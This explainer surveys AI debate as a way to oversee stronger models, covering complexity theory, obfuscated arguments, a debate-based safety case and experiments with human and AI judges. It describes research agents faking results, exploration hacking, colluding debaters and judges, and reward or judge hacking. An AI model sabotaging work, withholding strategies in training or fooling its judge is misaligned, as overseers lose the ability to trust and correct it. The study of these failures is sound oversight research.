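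PSPACE is the class of questions about who can force a win in a certain kind of two-player game, such as Go with a limit on the number of turns. The players alternate, the number and length of their moves grow polynomially with the length of the question, and a referee can work out the winner in polynomial time. (The usual, equivalent definition is that PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.) The theorem is that for any problem L in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play in a debate with polynomially many steps solves L. In other words, a judge who can decide only easy questions alone can decide far harder ones by listening to two perfect debaters.

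### Imperfect debaters and imperfect judges

Perfect play means that each debater always finds its best move, however much computation that takes. In the primes example, Bob has to know the true count in every range. Real models have limited computing power, and Irving and colleagues called their complexity results "analogies only". Training may not approach perfect play either. Irving and colleagues worried about a cycle in which both models learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then one starts lying again and beats the other.

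A limit on the length of a debate can also favour the liar. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes questions on which the honest debater must reveal many facts to prove its answer, while the liar only has to avoid revealing any of them. On other questions, the liar can keep making plausible but misleading points that each take a long time to rebut, until the judge runs out of patience.

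The theorem also assumes that the judge never errs on the last step. A human judge may reject a correct step because it contradicts something he already believes, and a debate that follows only one path may not give Bob a chance to change the judge's mind. The last step may also contain words the judge doesn't know. Irving and colleagues imagined a dispute about an advanced proof that comes down to whether a certain object is unique. The debaters agree that the object is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. A judge who doesn't know these terms can still see that the object must be unique. But the researchers expected readers to be uneasy about relying on that kind of inference, and wondered whether a debater could slip in a statement that only sounds logical.

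The halving method fails for simulations that involve chance. Alice could choose the random events so that every step is plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely, and Bob would have no wrong step to point to.

### Arguments too large to refute

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a more serious problem, which they found by having people debate physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, but neither could find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument.

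They illustrated it with RSA-2048, a published number of 2,048 binary digits that is the product of two primes. Fast tests show that it is not prime, but they do not reveal its factors. A dishonest debater defending the claim that it is prime can pick a number X and argue that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. An honest opponent knows that at least one of these statements is false. To identify a false one reliably, the opponent would have to be able to factor the number, which is thought to be far beyond existing computers.

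In the physics debates, the dishonest side built such arguments gradually. It looked for a related claim that would be true if its answer were right and had about an even chance of being true if its answer were wrong. It argued that the claim was true and that the claim supported its answer, then defended the claim in the same way. Eventually it either was defending something true or had collected enough false assumptions to prove almost anything.

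Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step, so the judge cannot simply distrust long arguments. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and exactly one is false. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A judge who checks 100 steps at random has a 10 per cent chance of finding the false one. The other 90 per cent of the time, he sees only correct steps, as he would if the whole argument were sound.

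In the experiment by Block and colleagues, adversarial procedure did better when the party in the right had a clue to the hidden fact. Here the honest debater has more than a clue because it knows the conclusion is false, but it still cannot find what it needs to show the judge. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater could check with that power. This excludes much of what experts know. For example, a physicist may be rightly confident of an answer because she has seen many similar problems, but be unable to write a proof that a layperson could follow.

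The researchers had already found remedies for simpler tricks in their experiments. For example, they allowed cross-examination to stop a debater from later changing the meaning of an ambiguous statement. The opponent can question a saved copy of the debater that does not know how the debate continued, and show the judge any inconsistency. But they had no remedy for obfuscated arguments.

### Writing the whole argument out

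*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by giving up the repeated splitting. Alice writes out her entire argument in steps small enough for a person to check. Bob reads it and points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can find any mistake because he can check every step himself.

Doubly efficient debate is so named because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. If the full argument takes T steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to about T log T, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with T. A person could therefore supervise a model that drafts long contracts by ruling on a few disputed sentences, instead of reading every page for small errors that could cost millions.

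Human judgements are often uncertain, so a second version of the protocol uses probabilities. For example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out one study because she thinks it has a clear flaw. She estimates that three quarters of people would agree. If Bob objects, the organisers ask human raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters. Where the argument involves chance, both models contribute to each random number, so neither can choose numbers that favour its side. This closes the gap in the halving method.

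This version also assumes that if the probability of each human judgement changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer changes by at most Kδ, where K is a fixed number. The judge's work grows with K², so the method saves effort only if K is well below the square root of T. Even when K is 1, the constants in the published protocol require millions of samples of a single disputed judgement, though such constants are usually much larger than needed in practice.

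The main drawback is that somebody has to write the argument out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument may be short in a form an AI can follow but impossibly long in a form a person can follow. If the human version grew with the square of the AI's version, for example, 10,000 steps would become 100 million. The debaters would then have to split the long version up again and explore only part of it, which brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments.

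Some of these problems may not need an opponent. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors had two models compete partly because the best-known theorems about checking a single model's proof fail when the computation consults human judgement. But *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends doubly-efficient proofs by a single model to such computations.

### Estimating where the mistake might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) went back to splitting claims but no longer required Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's figure is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. She earns a reward only if she is right, in proportion to the size of Bob's error. In the last round, human judgement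 replaces Bob's estimates.

Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with 12 subclaims that must all be true, and neither model can tell which one is false. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He then gives each subclaim an 11 in 12 chance of being true and the conclusion no chance. The subclaim Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is too low by only 1/12. If she hides the flaw the same way in the next round, his error falls to about 1/144, so she gains almost nothing by hiding it.

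But Bob can give the same reply to an honest Alice whose 12 subclaims are all true, and she also earns only 1/12. The protocol therefore works only for arguments whose conclusions change little when each subclaim is slightly in doubt. The 2025 paper calls an argument ρ-stable if changing the probability of every subclaim by at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε.

For example, Alice might claim that most of 12 studies found a drug effective, and eight of them did. To remove the majority, Bob has to say that two of the eight are wrong. If he spreads his doubt evenly, he must lower the probability of each by a quarter, and an honest Alice can collect a reward of 1/4 by challenging any of them. This argument has ρ = 4, compared with 12 for the chain in which every subclaim must be true.

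The available reward grows by a factor of ρ each round, so Alice gains more from exposing Bob than she lost to his earlier false estimates. If an honest Alice knows the answers to all the subclaims and has a stable argument with d levels, she can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). Against any other Alice, some Bob can limit her average reward to about that amount times the share of questions she answers correctly. He needs only moderately more computing power than she has, but the bound on how much he needs rises exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round, so arguments have to divide into a few parts at a time.

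To avoid accepting false arguments, the protocol also rejects true ones that are unstable, because it cannot tell the two apart. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say the method needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. The protocol is poorly suited to checking a mathematical proof, since one false lemma can ruin it. They suggest requiring proofs in Lean for mathematical subclaims and using debate for questions that depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

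The guarantee also holds only on average. Individual verdicts can still be wrong, but over many debates Alice does best by answering correctly. The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three of its authors found and fixed the mistake, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

### How much the judge must read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measured the judge's work by counting bits, the zeros and ones that make up the question and the debate. The Debate Query Complexity of a yes-or-no function f, written DQC(f), is the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to be certain of deciding f correctly when the honest side plays perfectly. Their main theorem is:

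PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)}

Here n is the length of the question in bits. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE in which the solver may also use a polynomially long piece of advice that depends on the question's length but not its content. In words, efficient debate can solve exactly those problems for which the amount the judge reads grows no faster than the logarithm of the question's length.

The proof relies on pointing to a single mistake. Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in the calculation, and Bob gives the address of one that he says is wrong. The judge reads the address, the disputed result and the two values that went into it. For a calculation with a million operations, the address takes about 20 bits and the three values take one bit each. For a trillion operations, the judge reads about 43 bits in total.

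These numbers are very small, but a human judge does not read isolated bits and may need an hour to rule on one disputed sentence. The theorem also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who could easily find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the judge can still read so little when the debaters' computing power is limited.

### Learning what the judge will accept

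Most of this theory is about how debaters should play when they already know how the judge will rule. During training, they have to learn this from the judge's verdicts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies this learning problem and finds that much depends on each debater's goal.

The natural goal of losing as few debates as possible in the worst case gives poor guidance to the responder, the debater who argues against the proposed answer. In the worst case, the proposer is right every time and has an unbeatable argument, so the responder loses every debate whatever it does. All strategies, including giving up, are therefore equally good by this standard.

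The paper gives an example in which the same yes-or-no question is asked repeatedly, and the proposer chooses an answer and one of two arguments. The strong argument leads the judge to the right answer whatever the responder says, while the weak one leads the judge to adopt whichever answer the responder supports. Suppose the responder always agrees with the proposer. The proposer has a one in four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the weak argument. If it does, it wins, has no incentive to change, and gives the wrong answer in every round. Over 1,000 rounds, the expected number of wrong answers is therefore at least 250.

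Lechner and colleagues recommend that debaters minimise regret instead, which counts only the losses they could have avoided. A responder with this goal contests every answer, and the expected number of wrong answers falls to at most 1.5, however many rounds there are. In general, the number of wrong answers is at most the sum of the two debaters' regrets. The example shows that a goal can sound sensible and still permit useless opposition, though real training might avoid the problem because it rewards a responder for the debates it actually wins.

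Debaters sometimes do better by cooperating than by opposing each other. In another constructed example, two opponents who minimise regret can be wrong in half of all rounds, while two cooperating debaters are wrong at most once. But the cooperating debaters share the goal of finding the right answer, and oversight is needed because nobody can be sure that a model has that goal. Irving and colleagues had considered rewarding both models for apparent honesty, but feared that the models would collude by telling consistent lies.

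Lechner and colleagues also found that learning from debate can be very sensitive to a judge's errors. For some problems, if the best cooperating debaters would make d mistakes with a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to k times d. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, the rate of mistakes eventually falls to the rate of wrong labels.

### Building a safety case

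A safety case lays out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use in a particular way. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. It runs for perhaps 12 hours on a task that would take people one or two weeks, then sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre.

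The case makes four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as it can.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small, known share of cases.
3. That share stays small during use, because the company keeps holding debates about the agent's work and retraining it on the results.
4. The company can tolerate that many mistakes, even if the agent makes them where they do the most harm.

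The second claim needs a standard of truth, which is hard to supply when nobody can check the answers. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process in which a judge rules on every path of argument and counterargument. This process would take too much work to run in practice. The case must show that debate gives nearly the same answers as the process, and that the process is nearly always right.

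Mathematicians can prove some of what the case requires, such as the existence of debaters that play well without impossible amounts of computing power. But the following premises depend at least partly on experiments, and Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet support them well enough for a strong case:

- Ordinary training methods can find honest play in a realistic time, and have actually done so instead of settling on something worse.
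- The models are not exploration hacking, which means avoiding certain strategies during training so that training never reinforces them. A model might, for example, never try a good counterargument that it does not want people to know about. One possible test is to keep training Bob while leaving Alice unchanged. If her rewards hardly fall, she was probably not holding back.
- Human judges make few systematic errors. Random errors should cancel out over many debates, but training rewards a model for exploiting a bias that most judges share. Researchers can compare verdicts with known answers in mathematics, though judges may do worse where nobody knows the answer.
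- The AI model that stands in for human judges, who are too slow to hear every debate, predicts their verdicts accurately and does not collude with the debaters.
- Most of the questions that matter have stable arguments. The sketch leaves the space for this evidence blank.
- Retraining happens often enough to catch changes in the agent's behaviour, and the data centre is secure enough to limit what a few bad actions can do.

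Before anyone used the agent's final paper, the company would hold several debates about it and reject the paper if it failed any of them. A sabotaged paper with a 20 per cent chance of surviving one debate would survive five only about three times in 10,000 if the debates failed independently. Their failures would probably be correlated, because the same models would argue each time before the same kind of judge.

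## Do judges decide more accurately after an AI debate?

A safety case based on debate needs judges who usually reach the right verdict, and researchers can test whether judges do so without training anyone to debate. They pick questions whose answers they know, have existing models or skilled people argue in front of a judge who doesn't know the answers, and count the correct verdicts.

The count means little without a baseline. The simplest baseline is the judge answering the same questions alone. Another is consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge may question the model, but there is no opponent. If judges are more accurate after a debate than alone, the arguments helped, and if they are more accurate than after consultancy, having an opponent helped. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that ordinary chatbot use is close to consultancy,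 because a person has to decide whether to accept one model's answer.

In most experiments, however, the researchers make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) introduced consultancy as a worst case, to show how badly things could go if training had rewarded a model for answers that only looked right. But a good assistant is right much more than half the time, so debate can beat this consultant without beating an ordinary adviser.

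In open consultancy, a fairer version, the consultant argues for whichever answer it prefers. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues tested something similar in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) by letting people chat with an unreliable assistant. Although nobody argued against the assistant, people did substantially better with it than it did alone, and better than they did without it.

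### Stories the judge could not read

The earliest experiments used people as debaters and found no benefit. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about long stories. Online workers then had 90 seconds to look through the story and choose an answer. Short quotations from the story made them more accurate, but adding arguments to the quotations did not improve their accuracy further.

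The arguments in that experiment did not respond to each other, so the researchers added counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) and gave the judges up to five minutes. Under the simpler of two scoring rules, the 16 judges answered correctly 74.8 per cent of the time without arguments and 72.2 per cent with arguments and counter-arguments, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

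In a study by Michael and colleagues, nineteen people, most of them from New York University's debating team, took turns as debaters and judges. Debaters could read the whole story, but judges saw only the arguments and the short quotations the debaters chose, which the software confirmed as genuine. Judges were right in 84 per cent of 154 debates and 74 per cent of 96 consultancies. The samples are modest, and a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 25 if debate made no difference.

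Both debaters had the story and neither could fake a quotation. Milgrom and Roberts expected opposed parties to bring out every relevant fact under these conditions. The judges' mistakes fit that explanation. In 52 per cent of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the crucial evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence. When judges reached a wrong verdict after a debate, the honest debater had often overlooked good evidence, or the judge had stopped the debate before anyone could answer the last point.

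Debate's advantage over consultancy depends heavily on how often the consultant lies. Judges were right in 60 per cent of the sessions with dishonest consultants. They were right in 74 per cent of all consultancy sessions, so they must have been right in about 88 per cent of those with honest consultants. If those two rates held, judges would have been as accurate with a consultant who defended the right answer 86 per cent of the time as they were with debates.

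When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters in the same experiment, debate showed no benefit. Judges were right 78 per cent of the time with debate and 80 per cent with consultancy. GPT-4 quoted the story poorly and lied unconvincingly, so judges were right more often when it defended the wrong answer than when it defended the right one. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had more success with AI debaters and stories hidden from the judges. Their human judges were right up to 88 per cent of the time, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025).

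### When nothing is hidden

Hiding a document from the judge is an artificial handicap, because in practice someone could usually hand it over. The harder problem for scalable oversight is a judge who has all the information but cannot reason about it as well as the debaters can. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested both situations on nine sets of questions, with language models instead of people as judges. In the main tests, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was both the debater and the consultant.

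Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy with assigned sides on every kind of task, but debate did not always improve on the judge working alone. When the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, debate helped every judge except the weakest, though all the judges did better when they were given the article. On text questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters, GPT-3.5 improved after debates, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no reliable change, and the small model Gemma 7B did worse than it had alone. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself.

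Kenton and colleagues then had a model argue for the answer it would have given anyway. The model's answer was right for 88 per cent of the questions with a hidden article, 84 per cent of the text questions with nothing hidden, and 71 per cent of the questions with pictures. In open consultancy the model argued unopposed, while in open debate a second model had to defend the other answer.

Judges in open consultancy believed the consultant about equally often whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, the opponent made judges much better at rejecting wrong answers but somewhat worse at accepting right ones. The critic in the example of the hundred claims had a similar effect. Because most of the answers were right, the extra false rejections had a large effect on overall accuracy. When the article was hidden from the judge, open consultancy produced more correct verdicts than open debate.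 When nothing was hidden, the strongest judge did about equally well under both, and weaker judges did better with the consultant.

So a good part of debate's lead over consultancy comes from making the consultant lie. The opponent is still useful, though. A developer who trains a model on the judge's verdicts may care most about false acceptances, because each one rewards the model for a mistake. Someone who only wants an answer from a model that is usually right might reasonably prefer the consultant.

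### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges in the story experiments had no reason to favour either answer at the start. Rahman and colleagues instead chose COVID-19, a subject on which people often have strong views. They collected 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as a comparison of homemade and surgical masks. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics. Each person judged a claim, took part in a three-round debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, and then judged the claim again. The models had reference sources to cite.

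| Judges | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate helped both groups by about seven points. Its advantage over consultancy was clear only for people with mainstream views, who abandoned a correct answer in 22.9 per cent of consultancies and 8.6 per cent of debates. For the sceptics, the final gap of 4.7 points between debate and consultancy could be due to chance. The 896 sessions analysed came from only 68 people, so the results are less certain than the number of sessions suggests.

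Here too the consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time. Combining the published figures for each type of session shows that consultants who were right raised the judges' accuracy from 62 to 84 per cent, while consultants who were wrong lowered it from 61 to 37 per cent, so on average the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. At those rates, judges would be as accurate with a consultant who was right about 70 per cent of the time as they were after the debates, but they would still accept many of that consultant's wrong answers.

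People's confidence was also more realistic after debates than after consultancies. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. It was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. The debate score is only slightly better than the 0.25 a person would get by always claiming to be 50 per cent sure.

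*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and supersonic aircraft. The researchers wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, from reliable sources but did not have experts check them. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it paid for research into such flights and then concluded that they were not viable. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both sides.

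The five experiments produced 507 human judgments, but the central comparison uses far fewer. Of 92 people who judged a statement before and after a debate about it, 38 were right beforehand (41.3 per cent) and 53 afterwards (57.6 per cent). Nineteen went from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. Of 80 people who questioned a consultant instead, 41 were right beforehand and 39 afterwards, yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

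The improvement after debate is probably real, because if people had changed their minds at random, more of those who began with the right answer should have switched to the wrong one. But the people who saw debates began below chance and did not end far above it, with 53 correct answers out of 92. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in eleven. The debate group also started ten points lower than the people who met a consultant, so they had more room to improve, and the nine-point gap between the two groups' final scores could easily be due to chance.

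In another experiment, 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same topic. They were right 58.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50.6 per cent before the debate. The sample is too small to tell whether that difference is reliable. If it were, it would suggest that people learned something about the topic rather than just which debater to believe.

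### A critic that may agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model, the proposer, solved a problem and argued for its solution. A critic read the solution and decided whether to agree or disagree, so neither had to defend an answer it thought was wrong. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The consultancy version was the same but had no critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles, which software can mark automatically, and the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

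A judge who accepts every solution looks good if most solutions are right, so the researchers did not use plain accuracy. They calculated an F1 score for each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect":

F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c)

Here a is the number of solutions that correctly receive the verdict, b the number that wrongly receive it, and c the number that should have received it but did not. Macro-F1 is the average of the scores for the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect". If 70 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge accepts all 100, accuracy is 70 per cent but macro-F1 is only 41 per cent, because the judge scores zero on "incorrect". In the hundred-claims example, adding the critic raises macro-F1 from 71 to 82 per cent.

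| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Debate's gain over consultancy, in points of macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0, or 7.3 with a simpler prompt |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4, could be chance |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2, could be chance |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |

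In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and judges did not reject noticeably more right ones. This is better than the result of Kenton and colleagues' open debates, where judges made fewer errors of one kind but more of the other. The reason may be that a critic who is free to agree seldom has to attack a sound answer.

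Elasky and colleagues found two differences between the pairings that succeeded and those that failed. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the two pairings that failed, the critic was either slightly worse than the judge or less than one point better. The judge also has to check what the critic says, for example by working through the input on which the program supposedly fails. In the successful pairings, the judge had done its own checking in at least 88 per cent of the correct verdicts reviewed, with or without a critic. With gpt-oss-20B as judge, the figure fell from 82 per cent in consultancy to 31 per cent in debate, because the judge often just summarised the two sides' arguments.

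The researchers call this a hypothesis because they have only five pairings. Both conditions held in all three successes and neither held in the two failures, so the data cannot show whether one alone would be enough. An organisation could still measure both conditions before relying on debate, at least on tasks with known answers.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. When the researchers removed the later rebuttals, the judges in the successful pairings gave the same verdict in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. Kenton and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between one round and three. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used trained debaters. On easy questions, its judges were right 82.5 per cent of the time after debates, 82.2 per cent after hearing a separate consultant for each answer, and 73.5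 per cent after hearing only one consultant. On hard questions, debate had a larger lead over the two consultants, 65.7 to 62.0 per cent.

If the later turns of a debate hardly affect the verdict, a company that wants one verdict on each answer can use a single critique, which is cheap. But the theory relies on those turns to narrow a long argument down to one step. In that case, the experiments have shown that a second opinion can be useful, but not that this narrowing works.

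### AI judges, votes and panels

Human supervision is slow and expensive, so developers would like AI models to do much of the judging. Carro and colleagues had several models judge their debates and collected nearly 200 verdicts from each. Claude Opus 4.5 was again the debater.

| AI judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
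| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain in accuracy and Gemma's loss are statistically reliable. Two other small models, from the Qwen and Llama families, also lost accuracy, but their losses could be due to chance.

These judges usually knew the answer already, so the researchers also instructed models to hold a true or a false general belief about each topic. After debates, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent when it had a false belief and rose from 91.4 to 93.4 per cent when it had a true one. Each version became a little more likely to give the answer that fitted its belief, much as supporters and opponents of the death penalty did after reading the same studies. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead improved from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent with a false belief. These results are hard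 to interpret because the instructions told the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the arguments were good enough. A model that kept to its belief may simply have been following the first instruction.

Rahman and colleagues had better results with similar instructions. They gave a GPT-4o judge the background and COVID-19 beliefs of each human participant. It was right 78.5 per cent of the time after debates in which the debaters also knew those details, compared with 69.8 per cent for a GPT-4o judge without them. But GPT-4o was also the debater, so it was not a weaker judge supervising a stronger model.

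Using several judges is another way to reduce errors. Carro and colleagues tested this by sorting human judges who had read the same debate into 72 hypothetical groups of three. A majority vote gave the right answer in 31 groups before the debates and 45 afterwards. Weighting each vote by the person's stated confidence raised these numbers to 33 and 47, or 45.8 and 65.3 per cent. The latter figure is the highest accuracy for people in the study, but it is only two groups more than the simple majority achieved.

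The gain from voting is roughly what one would expect. If three people are each right 58 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, their majority is right 62 per cent of the time. Confidence also somewhat predicted accuracy. Across two of the experiments, 61.3 per cent of judgments made after a debate were right. Of those made with at least 85 per cent confidence, 75.0 per cent were right, but these were little more than a quarter of all the judgments.

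Discussing the question with each other after reading a debate did not make people more accurate. In groups of two to four, accuracy was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

Discussion among AI judges can do harm. The researchers formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, gave two of them one belief and the third the opposite one, and let them discuss each debate. Outnumbered judges changed their answer 25.1 per cent of the time, and judges in the majority 8.2 per cent. When the panel had to agree, outnumbered judges gave way 53.8 per cent of the time. Requiring agreement lowered the panels' accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent.

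Outnumbered judges gave way more often when they were right than when they were wrong, even though those who were right were more confident on average. In panels of three that did not have to agree, outnumbered judges who were right gave up the correct answer 25.8 per cent of the time, and those who were wrong adopted it 17.7 per cent of the time. In panels of seven copies, the figures were 16.5 and 8.6 per cent. After adjusting for confidence, the difference could be due to chance.

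Panels that mixed different models did better. In mixed panels of seven, only 11.1 per cent of correct minority judges abandoned their answer, while 27.8 per cent of mistaken ones switched to the right answer. Discussion raised the accuracy of these panels from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. Their members also had different made-up personal backgrounds, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of mixing models from that of mixing backgrounds. Panels of seven copies of the same model were no more accurate than panels of three.

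### Why the results differ

Debate helps most reliably when it gives the judge a fact the judge did not have. This explains why hiding the story mattered so much, and why Parrish and colleagues found no benefit when judges could search the story. It may also explain why human judges gained more than AI judges in the supersonic aircraft debates. Carro and colleagues suggest that the models had probably seen the relevant facts in training, while most of the people did not know them.

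The programming tasks show that a critic can also help a judge who sees the whole program. The judge may not think of an input that breaks it, and a critic who names one saves the judge from searching for it, much as Bob saves the judge from counting all the primes.

The judge's ability also matters. A very weak judge may be unable to follow the arguments, as Gemma's results in two of the studies suggest, and a judge as able as the debaters has less to learn from them. But Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 began with almost the same accuracy, and after the same debates one became more accurate and the other less. Kenton and colleagues suspect that developers train models mostly to answer questions directly, so judging a debate is unfamiliar to the models. Some models may be better prepared for it than others.

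It is also not enough for the debater to be better than the judge at solving the problems. Qwen3.5-122B solved 73.7 per cent of the programming tasks alone and its judge solved 65.2 per cent. For gpt-oss-120B and its judge, the figures were 67.7 and 59.0 per cent. Although the gaps were nearly the same, debate helped only the Qwen judge. The Qwen critic was clearly better than its judge at recognising mistakes, but the gpt-oss critic was not.

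What a judge can learn from debaters depends on whether they choose their sides. A debater with an assigned side is like a devil's advocate, while a critic who is free to agree is closer to an authentic dissenter, whose decision to object is itself informative. In Elasky and colleagues' successful pairings, judges who heard the critic scored within three points of the critic's own score. An organisation that trusted the critic could have got nearly the same verdicts without a judge. Trusting the critics was reasonable here because nobody had trained them to win over a judge.

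## What changes when AI models are trained to win debates?

Developers who train a model on a judge's verdicts teach it to say whatever persuades that judge, including false claims. Most debaters in the experiments on judges' accuracy had no such training. The few groups that have tried it found that an opponent can keep a model honest for longer, but that the opponent also learns to fool the judge.

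### How a model learns to fool its judge

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, puts an AI judge in the place of a human rater. It repeats the following steps over thousands of questions:

1. The model writes several answers to a question.
2. An AI judge, which does not have the correct answer, scores each one.
3. Training adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

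The judge's random mistakes mostly cancel out, but suppose it also tends to accept any answer that sounds confident. Wrong answers in a confident tone will then often earn a reward, and training will make that tone more common. This is reward hacking, and it is also judge hacking because it exploits a systematic error in the judge.

| | At the start | After judge hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 50 |
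| Right answers the judge accepts | 54 | 48 |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 8 | 47 |
| Average reward | 0.62 | 0.95 |

The reward has risen by half while the model has become less accurate, so a developer who sees only the reward would think training was going well. Accuracy can drift downwards because training does little to preserve careful work once wrong answers pass almost as often as right ones.

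The tricks can be simple. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school arithmetic with AI judges. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The model correctly worked out that they drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A judge nearly five times the model's size accepted the answer.

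### Adding a critic to the training

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a critic prevents reward hacking. They used competition mathematics, where they could check each final answer against the true one, but kept the true answers out of the training. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed throughout and could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The model being trained, a version of the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, started slightly less accurate than the judge but soon overtook it.

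In the ordinary version, the model played a role called Alice. It wrote a solution, and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, a second player, Bob, wrote a short critique of the solution before the judge voted. The judge voted eight times. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. One model learned both roles. Each player could reason privately before writing, and the judge saw only the final text.

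The researchers tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

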